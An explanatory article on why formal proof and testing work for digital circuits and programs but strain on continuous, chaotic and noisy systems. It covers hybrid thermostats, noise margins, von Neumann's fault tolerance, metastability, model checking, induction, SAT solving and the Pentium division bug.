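# Verifying digital, analog and chaotic systems: why proof and testing work for logic circuits and strain on turbulence, chemistry and neural networks

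## What does it mean to verify a system?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated specification for every input and every behaviour the model allows. Engineers developed it for computer hardware and software, and have applied it to processor designs, compilers and operating system kernels. People who design aircraft wings or chemical reactors also worry that a system will do harm under conditions nobody tried, but they mostly rely on simulation, experiment and generous safety margins. People disagree about how much of that difference comes from the systems themselves and how much from habit and cost.

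### A thermostat with two states

Suppose a heater is either on or off, and a sensor reports once a second that the room is cold (below 19 degrees), fine, or hot (above 21). A cold reading switches the heater on, a hot reading switches it off, and a fine reading leaves it unchanged.

The *state* of a system is everything you need to know about it now to work out what it can do next. This machine's state is either "on" or "off". The *state space* is the set of all possible states, and a *transition* is a single step from one state to the next, which may be the same state. With two states and three readings, this machine has six transitions. Real computers differ from it mainly in size. In *Analog and Hybrid Computation*, Platzer describes a computer as a system that moves in separate steps through a large but finite state space of *d* bits.

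A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For the thermostat, one might be that the heater is off one second after a hot reading. A *test* runs the system on one chosen case and compares the outcome with the specification. A *proof* shows by argument that the specification holds in every case. If the heater is on when a hot reading arrives, it turns off, and if it is already off, it stays off. The heater has no other states, so the specification holds however long the machine runs and whatever the weather.

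Six tests, one per transition, would establish just as much, provided the tester can put the machine into either state. On a system this small, exhaustive testing is a proof. As the number of states grows, exhaustive testing becomes impractical, and testing no longer amounts to a proof. Mayo (2017), in *Robust Digital Computation in the Physical World*, a talk from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that N bits give 2^N states and concludes that testing cannot reveal everything a real digital system might do. A 64-bit register has about 1.8 × 10^19 states.

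### The same thermostat with a temperature

The room, of course, has more than three temperatures. Henzinger (1996), in *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, gives a version of the thermostat in which the temperature *x* varies continuously:

- with the heater off, $dx/dt = -0.1x$, so the room cools towards 0 degrees;
- with the heater on, $dx/dt = 5 - 0.1x$, so the room warms towards 50.

The heater is initially off, and the temperature is 20 degrees. The heater may switch on once the temperature falls below 19 and must switch on by 18. It may switch off once the temperature rises above 21 and must switch off by 22. Engineers call a system that combines continuous change with discrete switching a *hybrid system*.

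A state is now a pair, the heater's mode and the temperature, and there are uncountably many such pairs, so nobody can list them. Platzer points out that the system also has no "next" state while the temperature drifts, because between any two moments there is always another. Nor does the starting state determine what happens later. With the heater off, the temperature follows $20e^{-0.1t}$, which reaches 19 after about half a unit of time and 18 after about one. The model allows the heater to come on at any moment in between, so a test shows just one of infinitely many possible runs.

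Proof still works after this change, because one argument can cover a whole range of temperatures. When the heater is on, the temperature rises at every point below 50, and when it is off, the temperature falls. The switching rules turn the heater off by 22 and on by 18, so a temperature that starts between 18 and 22 stays there. This condition is an *invariant*, meaning that it is true at the start and every later step or continuous change preserves it.

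Much of verification consists of checking *reachability*, which is whether a system that starts in one set of states can ever enter another. Suppose the thermostat has a third mode, "alarm", which it enters if the temperature drops below 17. To check whether the room can get dangerously cold, we then check whether any run reaches the alarm mode. Henzinger defines the reachability problem as whether some run from an initial state visits a given mode, and treats it as the basic task in checking safety requirements.

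*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system as a state space *X*, a set of initial states $X_0$ inside it, and a function *f* that takes each state to its successor. A trajectory is the sequence $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ with $x_{k+1} = f(x_k)$. The system satisfies a specification when the trajectory from *every* $x_0$ in $X_0$ satisfies it. Specifications can require progress as well as safety. The guide's main example is a wheeled robot that must eventually come within 8 units of a goal, and until then must stay more than 5 units from an obstacle.

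Peper and colleagues also describe how the two thermostats relate. The two-state machine sorts temperatures into three cells and uses only the cell, not the exact temperature, which makes it a *discrete abstraction*. A guarantee about an abstraction carries over to the continuous system if the cells cover every real state and the abstraction has a transition for every step the real system can take. The abstraction may also allow behavior that never occurs in the real system. For instance, the two-state machine accepts a cold reading one second after a hot one, which doesn't happen in an ordinary room. Such an *over-approximation* can raise false alarms, but it is *sound*, meaning that it never leads us to call an unsafe system safe.

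### Verification, validation and the specification

Suppose someone opens a window and the room loses heat three times as fast. Even at full power, the heater then drives the temperature towards 5/0.3, about 16.7 degrees, so the room ends up below 17. The proof is still correct for the equation with 0.1 in it, but that equation no longer describes the room.

*Verification* means checking whether the model meets the specification, which mathematics can settle. Checking whether the model describes the real system well enough is called *validation* and requires measurements, such as how fast the room cools. Digital hardware can also differ from its model. The textbook *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) warns that the abstractions behind hardware proofs deliberately leave out fluctuating power, ageing components and overheating, and that assumptions about how a formula represents a physical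 device can be subtly wrong.

The specification can also be flawed. A thermostat whose only requirement is that the heater never takes the room above 22 degrees can satisfy it by never switching the heater on. The verification would be correct and the model might fit the house perfectly, but the house would go unheated. According to Mayo, a formal guarantee covers only the requirements that a developer wrote down, and it holds only within the model.

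Some desirable requirements are very hard to write down. In the comments on the online essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one software developer grants that a program could carry a proof of its own complete behaviour, but asks how anyone would specify that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The requests that trigger the bug might each look harmless. To state the requirement, whoever writes the proof would need to know every way that systems outside the program can fail.

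Fields use "verification" and "validation" differently. In computational physics, "verification" usually means checking that a program solves its equations accurately. Software engineers often use "validation" to mean checking whether the specification is what the customer wanted.

### Digital, analog, continuous, chaotic, noisy

"Digital", "analog", "chaotic" and "noisy" describe different properties, though people often divide all systems into digital and analog and treat chaos and noise as analog.

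A quantity is *continuous* if it can take any value within a range. Mayo's working definition of a *digital* system is a physical system with discrete states, built from many elements that can change independently, that turns discrete inputs into discrete outputs. The word "physical" matters because voltages are continuous, and the circuit's design makes them settle near one of two levels. Nobody could run an analog simulation of the billions of transistors in a large chip. *On Specifications and Proofs of Timed Circuits* (2022) groups electronic circuits with mechanical systems and chemical processes because they all process continuous information, and credits much of the success of computer science to describing them with discrete values.

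*Analog* is a narrower word than *continuous*. Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, ties it to how a machine represents numbers, with a physical quantity standing for a variable. In the differential analyser that Vannevar Bush built around 1930, a disc rests on a turntable. Its distance from the centre stands for the value of a function, and the number of turns it makes stands for the area under the curve. These parts move smoothly, but Maley shows that analog computers also had elements with sudden breaks in their behaviour, some of them there to imitate the slack between gears. A clock whose second hand jumps once a second is a more familiar example of an analog device that moves in steps. Maley concludes that analog and digital are neither opposites nor the only two options. On this account, a turbulent river is continuous but neither analog nor digital, because it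 represents nothing.

*Chaos* is bounded, deterministic motion in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, at an average rate called the Lyapunov exponent. A chaotic system started twice from exactly the same state does the same thing both times, but it is hard to predict because nobody can measure that state exactly. *Noise* is random disturbance, which makes a system hard to predict even if its starting state is known exactly, because the same start can lead to different outcomes.

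An audio amplifier is analog, continuous and somewhat noisy, as anyone can hear by turning up the volume with nothing playing, but it is not chaotic. If its gain is 20, two inputs that differ by a millivolt give outputs that differ by 20 millivolts, and the gap does not grow over time.

A pseudo-random number generator is the reverse case. One of the earliest, the middle-square method, squares a four-digit number and keeps the middle four digits of the eight-digit result. Starting from 1234, it produces 5227, 3215, 3362. Starting from 1235, it produces 5252, 5835, 0472. The difference grows from 1 to 25, then 2,620, then 2,890, although the system is digital, deterministic and free of noise. This is not strictly chaos, because different seeds always differ by at least 1 and the sequence must start repeating within 10,000 steps, since there are only 10,000 possible states. With so few states,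 a computer can check any claim about the sequence by trying every seed.

Mayo uses the word more loosely and calls today's typical digital designs chaotic, meaning that a small error spreads through them. In one demonstration, every network had 20 logic elements and correctly added two one-bit numbers. Errors tended to die out when the elements averaged fewer than two inputs and to cascade when they averaged more. Mayo then ran a *model checker*, a program that exhaustively explores a model's states, on one network of each kind, allowing any single bit to flip. An error at any of the 20 time steps could corrupt the chaotic network's answer, but only an error in the last five could corrupt the other's. The model checker gave a definite result for both networks, even though the chaotic one was more sensitive to errors.

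### The claim

The claim that proof and testing suit digital systems but fail for turbulent or chemical ones has stronger and weaker versions. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that verifying or validating a numerical model of a natural system is impossible, because natural systems are never closed and different models can yield the same results. Agreement with observation can confirm a model, it says, but only partially. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like the complete symbolic rules that proofs depend on. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that one proposal involving DNA would require about a thousand years of microbiology, plus quantum chemistry.

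Others reject the claim or work as if it were false. Steve Omohundro, replying to Dickson, said that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, that engineering disciplines have formal models grounded in those laws, and that engineers can choose to build systems whose safety is provable. Another commenter objected that the approximations from basic physics to something like freezing water are local, and that scientists find them partly by measuring at the higher level. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) surveys methods that divide a continuous state space into finitely many cells, verify the resulting finite model and carry the guarantee back to the original system.

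The disagreement is partly about what fails. Oreskes and colleagues' objections concern how well a model fits nature, which is validation. These objections leave open whether anyone can prove things about the equations of a turbulent flow, and such a proof would do little to answer them.

Proof may not suit all digital systems. Mayo cites the theorems of Turing and Rice, which show that no algorithm can predict the behaviour of an arbitrary program, and adds that designers must constrain a system to make it analysable. Testing may even work better for analog systems than for digital ones. An amplifier that works at 1.0 and 1.1 volts very likely works at 1.05, but a program that handles 1234 correctly can fail on 1235.

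Proof does not fail for every continuous system. The thermostat's temperature is continuous, and a few lines of argument showed that it stays between 18 and 22 degrees. But the thermostat has one continuous variable and simple equations. A turbulent flow is continuous and chaotic and has an enormous number of interacting variables. A reaction among a handful of molecules is noisy. For many industrial mixtures, chemists do not have reliable reaction rates to put into a model. Any of these difficulties could defeat a proof, and the remedies would differ. The difficulty also depends on the specification, because predicting the exact path of an eddy is much harder than showing that the pressure on a wall stays below a limit.

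Neural networks are hard to classify as either discrete or continuous systems. They run on digital hardware as finite strings of bits, but the people who try to verify them mostly treat them as functions of real numbers.

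## How does a physical circuit come to behave as discrete logic?

Voltages in a processor vary continuously, and the physics of a transistor doesn't single out two values. Designers create two values by building gates that push every voltage towards one end of the range or the other, and by making sure that the rest of the circuit uses a voltage only after it has settled there.

### Thresholds and restoration

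The simplest gate is the inverter, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. In the usual modern design, two transistors sit in series between the supply and ground, and the output wire connects between them. A low input turns on the upper transistor and turns off the lower one, so current from the supply raises the output voltage. A high input does the opposite. For inputs in between, both transistors conduct partly, and the output falls smoothly but steeply as the input rises.

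Take a made-up inverter with a 1-volt supply and a simplified response:

- as the input rises from 0 to 0.40 volts, the output falls from 1.00 to 0.96;
- as the input rises from 0.40 to 0.60, the output falls from 0.96 to 0.04;
- as the input rises from 0.60 to 1.00, the output falls from 0.04 to 0.

Engineers summarise such a curve with four voltages. The highest input that counts as a 0 is $V_{IL}$, here 0.40, and the lowest that counts as a 1 is $V_{IH}$, here 0.60. If the input is outside the gap between them, the output is at most $V_{OL} = 0.04$ when it should be a 0 and at least $V_{OH} = 0.96$ when it should be a 1. The *noise margins*, $V_{IL} - V_{OL}$ and $V_{OH} - V_{IH}$, are both 0.36 volts. A wire between two of these inverters can pick up that much interference and the receiving gate will still respond correctly.

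Suppose interference raises a 0 to 0.35 volts. The inverter it feeds outputs 0.965 volts, and the next inverter outputs 0.0035 volts. The two gates cut the error by a factor of 100 because, on the flat parts of the curve, each gate passes on only a tenth of any disturbance. Analog amplifiers with a gain of one would have passed on all 0.35 volts and added their own noise.

The flat parts can exist only because the middle is steep. The two noise margins add up to $(V_{OH} - V_{OL}) - (V_{IH} - V_{IL})$, so they can both be positive only if the output changes more than the input across the gap. The gate must therefore have a gain above one somewhere in the gap. Here the gain is 0.92/0.20, or 4.6. A network of resistors alone cannot provide this gain, but a transistor can because it draws on the power supply.

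The inverters' steep response can also turn a disturbed 0 into a 1. If interference lifts the 0 to 0.55 volts, the first inverter outputs 0.27 volts and the second outputs 0.973. The bit is now wrong, but its voltage is as clean as a correct bit's. An input of exactly 0.50 volts gives 0.50 volts at every stage, however long the chain.

Gates also take time to respond. When the inputs of an adder change, carries travel from one bit position to the next, and for a while the output wires carry wrong values and in-between voltages. Most digital circuits therefore have a clock, a signal that rises at regular intervals, and *flip-flops*, one-bit memory cells that copy their input when the clock rises and hold it until the next rise. Designers make the clock period longer than the delay of the slowest path through the logic, and they keep each flip-flop's input steady for a short time before and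 after the clock edge. Proofs about logic designs usually assume that these timing conditions hold.

### Reliable circuits from unreliable gates

Noise margins protect against disturbances of limited size, but not against a gate that occasionally gives the wrong output, because later gates restore a wrong value just as well as a right one. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952) assumed that every gate fails independently with probability ε and asked whether a large machine could still be reliable.

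Without precautions it could not. Consider a one-bit memory that keeps its value by feeding its output back to its input. If $\rho_s$ is the probability that the bit is still right after *s* cycles, then

$$\rho_{s+1} - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(\rho_s - \tfrac12\right).$$

With ε at 0.5%, the bit is correct 68% of the time after 100 cycles and 50.3% of the time after 500. Gács (1986) concludes more generally that stored information decays without active maintenance.

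Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of a circuit and take a majority vote, with a voting gate that is itself unreliable. If each copy is wrong with probability η, the vote is wrong with probability

$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

If each voting gate has an error probability ε of 1%, repeated voting reduces an initial error rate of 10% to 3.7%, then 1.4%, and eventually to about 1%. If ε is 20%, the error rate rises from 10% to 22%, then 27%, and approaches 50%, where the output carries no information about the original bit. This loss occurs whenever ε is above 1/6.

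A real circuit also has to compute something between votes, which adds errors, so von Neumann's full construction needed gates that fail less than 0.73% of the time. Even then, the answer could not be more reliable than the last gate. Each extra step of logic also roughly tripled the number of gates, so a calculation 160 steps deep would have needed about 2 × 10^76 of them.

A second construction, *multiplexing*, avoids both problems by carrying each bit on a bundle of *N* wires. The bundle stands for 1 if at least 93% of the wires are on and for 0 if at most 7% are on. Anything between counts as a malfunction. A restoring stage follows each logical operation. It shuffles and recombines the wires so that a bundle with few wires on ends up with fewer, and one with nearly all of them on gets closer to all, much as the pair of inverters restored a voltage. The shuffling matters because the calculations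 are valid only if errors on different wires are independent.

A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NAND gates alone can build any logic circuit. Von Neumann found that multiplexing them works only if ε, the probability that a gate malfunctions, is below about 1.07%. With ε at 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and one of 10,000 wires in only a few of every 10 billion. A machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every 5 microseconds, would have needed bundles of about 14,000 wires to average eight hours between errors, which von Neumann called impractical with the components of the day. A 1977 result showed that redundancy growing only logarithmically is enough for any Boolean function, according to a case study of multiplexing that used PRISM, a model checker for systems with random behaviour.

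### What happens above the threshold

Von Neumann's percentages were limits of particular constructions, and a better design might have tolerated a higher failure rate. Pippenger showed in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise* (1988) that the tolerable rate is strictly below one half for every *formula*, meaning a circuit in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate. In *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, Hajek and Weller then found that the exact limit for formulas with three-input gates is 1/6, the same number as in the voting formula.

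Evans and Pippenger (1995), in a paper also called *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that the noise limit for two-input NAND gates is $(3-\sqrt7)/4$, about 8.86%. Unger's *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* extended this to formulas that mix every kind of two-input gate, and showed that reliable computation fails even at the threshold itself.

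This happens because information fades with depth. If a function depends on *n* inputs and every gate has two, at least one input must pass through about $\log_2 n$ gates to reach the output. Unger tracked how much flipping that input changes the probability that each wire carries a 1. When gate noise is at or above the threshold, this difference shrinks on average from gate to gate, until the input barely affects the output. Adding redundant gates doesn't help, because they are just as noisy. A formula can still beat guessing by a fixed amount, but only on functions with a limited number of inputs.

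Real circuits reuse results, and for such circuits Unger only conjectures the same threshold. The best proved upper bound for two-input gates is higher, at about 14.6%. *Doeblin Curves* (2026) derives similar limits for noisy gates whose signals take more than two values.

Evans and Pippenger's construction assumes that every gate fails at the same rate. It relies on errors cancelling one another, so it can become less reliable if some gates improve. Unger (2010), in *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible*, proved that there is a failure rate below 8.86% at which reliable formulas exist if all gates share it, but not if an adversary may make some of the gates perfect. At that rate, an upper bound on each gate's failure rate is not enough to guarantee that a reliable formula exists.

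### How real hardware fails

Working chips fail far less often than these thresholds allow, but their errors are not always independent and random, as von Neumann assumed they would be. A particle from a cosmic ray shower can deposit enough charge in a memory cell to flip its bit without damaging the cell. In ordinary computer memory, which stores bits as charge on tiny capacitors, rapidly repeated access to one row can drain charge from neighbouring rows and change bits that no program wrote to. An attacker can trigger this on purpose, so the errors need not be random. A processor core with a manufacturing defect or worn transistors can also return wrong results for certain instructions without reporting an error. Running a program three times on that core and taking the majority result may give the same wrong answer.

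Memory makers add check bits that let the hardware correct most flipped bits. Mayo considers this largely effective for stored data but notes that it does not protect arithmetic. Mayo estimated in 2017 that, on a machine doing 10^18 operations a second, one type of error-correcting memory would still let through about one undetected error a day. That is roughly one per 10^23 operations, but it would still mean about 30 errors in a month-long simulation.

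Proof can cover some of these faults. If a gate becomes unreliable, the circuit can do everything it could before and some things it could not, so a model in which that gate's output is arbitrary is an over-approximation of the faulty circuit. Mayo notes that proofs of safety properties often use such simplified models to save effort. When a simplification matches a fault, the proof also shows, with no extra work, that the property holds despite that fault. Someone still has to check that the physical damage fits the model.

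### Buridan's principle

Even flawless gates cannot guarantee discrete behavior. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) states the general principle that no device can turn an input with a continuous range of values into a discrete decision within a bounded time. His example is the old story of an ass that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. If the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and $A_t(x)$ is the ass's position at time *t* when it starts at *x*, then $A_t(0) = 0$ and $A_t(1) = 1$, because an ass that starts at a bale stays there. If the laws of physics make $A_t(x)$ a continuous function of *x*, it cannot jump from 0 to 1, so for some starting points the ass is still between the bales at time *t*. This holds for every *t*, so the ass can starve before it reaches either bale.

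The usual proposed fix, having the device detect that it is undecided and pick a default, fails because detecting indecision is itself a yes-or-no decision about a continuous quantity and so has the same problem. Random noise does not help either. It makes deliberately balancing a ball on a knife edge practically impossible, but it is as likely to nudge back a ball that is about to fall as to nudge off a balanced one. The argument depends on continuity, and Lamport concedes that no experiment of finite precision could confirm continuity or show that a decision takes unbounded time. In practice, the argument means that a decision may occasionally take far longer than anyone expects.

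Ordinary logic avoids this problem because its inputs do not have a continuous range. A continuous function can send every voltage below 0.40 to a 1 and every voltage above 0.60 to a 0 if its output is unrestricted in between. The gap between $V_{IL}$ and $V_{IH}$ provides this transition region, and the clock keeps signals out of it whenever a flip-flop samples them. Signals that do not follow the clock, such as a key press, a network packet or data from a part of the chip with its own clock, can be in the gap when sampled. *Metastability and Synchronizers* (Ginosar, 2011) explains that any flip-flop can be made to fail by changing its input at the moment the clock rises.

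The flip-flop may then become *metastable*, which means that it hovers near the balance point between 0 and 1. The core of a flip-flop is typically two inverters in a ring, and for the made-up inverter above the balance point is 0.50 volts. Any deviation from it grows like $e^{t/\tau}$, where τ is a time constant of the circuit. To be still undecided after a time *t*, the flip-flop must have started within a distance of balance proportional to $e^{-t/\tau}$, and the chance of that shrinks at the same rate. This gives the standard formula for the mean time between failures,

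$$\text{MTBF} = \frac{e^{t/\tau}}{T_0 \, f_c \, f_d},$$

where *t* is the time allowed for settling, $f_c$ is the clock frequency, $f_d$ is how often the incoming signal changes, and $T_0$ is a constant fitted to the flip-flop.

The University of Washington's *Calculating probability of failure* gives 0.4 seconds for $T_0$ and 1.5 nanoseconds for τ as typical values, which suit older parts. With a 10 MHz clock and an input that changes a million times a second, the formula gives:

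| Time allowed for settling | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|
| 50 nanoseconds | 75 seconds |
| 60 nanoseconds | 16 hours |
| 70 nanoseconds | 18 months |
| 80 nanoseconds | 1,150 years |

The failure rates of separate flip-flops add up, so a system with a thousand of them at the 80-nanosecond setting would fail about once a year. The usual protection is a *synchroniser*, two flip-flops in a row, which gives the first most of a clock cycle to settle before the second samples it. Electronic Design's *Clock Domain Crossing and Synchronizers (Part 2)* reports that most chip design kits now include ready-made synchronisers. Designers still have to know where to put them, because metastability does not appear in logic simulation or in formal analysis of the design, as *Full Flow Clock Domain Crossing* warns. Both methods work with 0s and 1s, so they do not represent a flip-flop whose output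 is in between.

### A thermostat that may hesitate

Every digital controller that measures the physical world faces this problem. In *Theorem-Proving Analysis of Digital Control Logic Interacting with Continuous Dynamics* (2015), Hulette, Armstrong, Mayo and colleagues proved temperature bounds for a thermostat without assuming that it ever makes a clean decision. They checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

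Let *x* be an object's temperature above its surroundings. Once per unit of time, the thermostat compares *x* with a threshold $x^*$ and, if *x* is lower, delivers a pulse of heat that raises it by *H*. Between pulses the object cools at a rate α, so from time *n* to time *n* + 1

$$x(t) = \big(x(n) + H\theta\big)\,e^{-\alpha(t-n)}.$$

Buridan's principle rules out an ideal thermostat, in which θ would be 1 below the threshold and 0 above it. The model therefore requires θ = 1 only when *x* is more than a small amount *w* below the threshold, and θ = 0 only when it is more than *w* above. Within *w* of the threshold, θ may be anything from 0 to 1, and the object may get half a pulse.

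For a temperature that starts between *A* and *B*, that range is an invariant provided that

$$A \le \min\left(\frac{H}{e^{\alpha}-1},\; (x^*-w)e^{-\alpha}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad B \ge x^* + w + H.$$

Mayo's slides set out the proof as four cases, two for each bound:

- If *x* is below $x^* - w$, the full pulse arrives, and the first condition on *A* says that it makes up for one interval of cooling.
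- If *x* is at or above $x^* - w$, one interval of cooling cannot take it below *A* even with no heat at all.
- If *x* is at or below $x^* + w$, even a full pulse cannot take it above *B*.
- If *x* is above $x^* + w$, no pulse comes and the object only cools.

Each interval therefore begins and ends within the bounds, and by induction this holds for all time. With a threshold of 20 degrees, a 5-degree pulse, α = 0.2 and *w* = 0.5, the temperature stays between 15.9 and 25.5. A thermostat with perfect decisions would keep it between 16.3 and 25, so allowing for hesitation widens the range by about half a degree at each end.

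The proof divides temperatures into two cases at an exact real number. No device can do this reliably, but the proof doesn't have to measure anything, because one of the cases must hold and the conclusion follows from either. Mayo's group therefore used axioms to represent the real numbers in Coq instead of approximating them with a computer's rounded arithmetic. The width *w* describes a physical device, so only measurement can support the value claimed for it.

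Indecision is harmless in the thermostat because, near the threshold, a full pulse, no pulse and anything in between are all acceptable. In other tasks, the intermediate outcomes are not acceptable. In Lamport's example, a driver at an unguarded railway crossing would be safe waiting for the train or crossing ahead of it, but not halfway across the track.

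## Why can a digital design be proved correct?

Once noise margins and a clock confine a circuit to 0s and 1s, its designers know exactly what it can do next, because they write the design in a language that gives each flip-flop's next value as a logical function of the current values and the inputs. This description determines the *transition relation*, the set of all pairs (*s*, *s′*) such that the circuit can go from state *s* to state *s′* in one clock cycle. The designers don't have to measure this relation the way they would have to measure how fast a room cools. A damaged gate can make the circuit depart from the relation, so a proof about the design covers only hardware that works as designed.

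### A counter, by search

Take a counter with three flip-flops, which together hold a number from 0 to 7 in binary. It starts at 0. In each clock cycle, the number stays the same if an input called *go* is 0 and rises by one if *go* is 1. There are two exceptions when *go* is 1: 5 goes back to 0, and 7 also goes back to 0 because 8 does not fit in three bits. Another part of the chip shuts down whenever it reads a 7, so the specification is that the counter never holds 7.

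The simplest model checkers keep a list of the states they have found and follow every transition out of each one. For the counter, the whole search fits in a table:

| State | Possible next states | New to the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5, 0 | none |

Every transition from a listed state now leads to a listed state, so no run can leave the list, whatever its length or inputs. The list does not contain 7, so checking twelve transitions has proved the specification for infinitely many runs.

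If the designer had forgotten the rule that sends 5 back to 0, the search would have continued to 6 and 7. The model checker would then have printed the path from 0 to 7 as a *counterexample*, which an engineer can replay in a simulator. Clarke and Emerson in the United States, and Queille and Sifakis in France, independently devised model checking in the early 1980s.

### The same counter, by induction

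Induction needs an invariant that carries over from each state to the next, like the thermostat's range of 18 to 22 degrees. The condition "the number is not 7" fails because 6 satisfies it and can be followed by 7. The counter never reaches 6, but the induction step has to consider every state that satisfies the condition, including unreachable ones.

A stronger condition works, namely that the number is at most 5:

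- The counter starts at 0, which is at most 5.
- If *go* is 0, the number does not change.
- If *go* is 1 and the number is 5, the next number is 0.
- If *go* is 1 and the number is 4 or less, the next number is 5 or less.

A number that is at most 5 is not 7, so the specification holds.

The search had to visit every reachable state, but the induction didn't visit any. For a 64-bit counter that returns to 0 after 10^19, a program that visits a billion states a second would need about 317 years to finish the search. The induction stays the same length, with 10^19 in place of 5. If the counter could have unlimited digits, the same induction would cover every wrap value the designer might choose, even though those counters together have infinitely many states. The difficulty with induction is finding the invariant, whether a person or a program does it.

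### State explosion and ways around it

A design with *n* bits of memory has 2^*n* states. Twenty copies of the three-bit counter, each with its own *go* input, have 60 flip-flops but about 3.7 × 10^15 reachable states, and every further copy multiplies that by six. Engineers call this growth *state explosion*. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 128 billion bits, too few to store even one bit per state. The twenty counters don't interact, so a model checker can check them one at a time. When parts do interact, checking them separately requires assume-guarantee rules, which specify what each part may assume about the others.

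*Symbolic* model checking describes sets of states with formulas instead of listing each state. The counter never reaches 6 (110 in binary) or 7 (111), so its reachable states are exactly those whose two left-hand bits are not both 1. In a 64-bit design, the same short condition would describe about 1.4 × 10^19 states.

The classic way to store such formulas is a *binary decision diagram*, a flowchart that tests one bit at a time and merges identical branches. For the counter, it tests the left-hand bit and accepts the state if that bit is 0; otherwise it accepts the state only if the middle bit is 0. The model checker starts with the diagram for the initial state, adds the states reachable in one more step, and repeats until the diagram stops changing. If the order of the tests is fixed, each set of states has exactly one diagram, so it is easy to check whether the set has changed. Burch,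 Clarke and colleagues reported in 1990 that they had checked a simple processor pipeline with more than 10^20 states in this way.

Bryant proved that the decision diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially with the number of bits, no matter what order the bits are tested in. The search can also take too many rounds. The diagrams for the 64-bit counter are tiny, but each round adds only one new number, so the plain method would need 10^19 rounds.

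*Satisfiability solving* turns the problem into a single logical formula. If *I* describes the initial states, *T* the transition relation and *B* the bad states, then the design can reach a bad state in exactly *k* steps if some choice of bits makes this formula true:

$$I(s_0) \wedge T(s_0,s_1) \wedge \dots \wedge T(s_{k-1},s_k) \wedge B(s_k).$$

A solver guesses the value of one bit, works out what follows, and goes on to the next. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses that caused it and adds a rule against that combination, which often eliminates a vast number of other cases. No known method is fast on every formula, but solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables from chip designs. If the formula has no solution, the design is safe at step *k* but might fail at a later step.

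Induction removes that limit. To check a proposed invariant *J*, the solver looks for a single step that breaks it:

$$J(s) \wedge T(s,s') \wedge \neg J(s').$$

With "not 7" as *J*, the solver returns the step from 6 to 7. Bradley's IC3 algorithm, published in 2011, uses such steps to build the invariant automatically. It checks whether any other state leads to 6. None does, and the counter doesn't start at 6, so the algorithm adds "not 6" to the condition. "Not 6 and not 7" is the same as "at most 5", and the solver finds no step that breaks it.

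Solvers can also compare two versions of a design, which engineers call *equivalence checking*. Suppose the counter sends a *done* signal when it holds 5, or 101 in binary. The original circuit checks all three bits, and a new version saves a gate by checking only the outer two. The equivalence checker feeds both versions the same bits and adds a gate that outputs 1 when they disagree. The solver then searches for an input that makes this gate output 1, and finds 111, which is 7. But the counter never holds 7, so the checker can add "at most 5" to the formula, and then no disagreement remains. Chip companies run checks like this after their tools rearrange a design to make it smaller or faster.

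All these shortcuts depend on structure in the design. SHA-256, a standard function for fingerprinting files, is a finite calculation whose steps are all public, but nobody knows whether any 256-bit input gives an output of all zeros. If the function behaves like a random one, there is about a 63% chance that such an input exists. Its designers mixed the bits thoroughly to leave no pattern to exploit, and there are far too many inputs, 2^256, to try them all. Most chips are easier to verify because engineers build them from counters, queues and adders that they need to understand, and because any one property usually depends on a small part of the design.

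### The Pentium division bug

Chip makers mostly relied on simulation until 1994, when Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel estimated that the error affected one in nine billion random divisions, so a billion random tests would have missed it about 89% of the time. The company set aside $475 million, mostly to replace the chips.

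The Pentium did long division in base 4, with quotient digits from −2 to 2. At each step it multiplied the remainder by 4, looked up the next digit in a table, and subtracted that digit times the divisor. The digits still to come can account for at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + …, or two-thirds, of the divisor. The method therefore works only if it maintains the invariant that the remainder's absolute value never exceeds two-thirds of the divisor.

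For example, with a divisor of 1 and a remainder of 0.66, the next step starts from 2.64. Choosing the digit 2 reduces the remainder to 0.64, but choosing 0 leaves it at 2.64, which is too large for later digits to correct. Five entries in the Pentium's table contained 0 where they should have contained 2. An attempt to prove the invariant would have failed at those entries, however rarely random divisions used them.

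After the recall, chip makers began using proof to check arithmetic. In 1995, Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann used a theorem prover to prove that the division algorithm of AMD's K5 processor was correct. For the Core i7, Intel's engineers used formal verification as the main way to check the unit that carries out the processor's basic operations, and entirely dropped the usual coverage-driven testing of that unit.

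### Proofs about programs

A running program is also a transition system. Its state is the contents of the processor's registers and memory, and each instruction is a transition. There are far too many states to search, so proofs about large programs rely on invariants, often one for each loop and data structure. Engineers usually write these proofs in a *proof assistant* such as Coq, which Mayo's group used for the thermostat. The proof assistant checks the proof, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote it, as long as the checker is correct.

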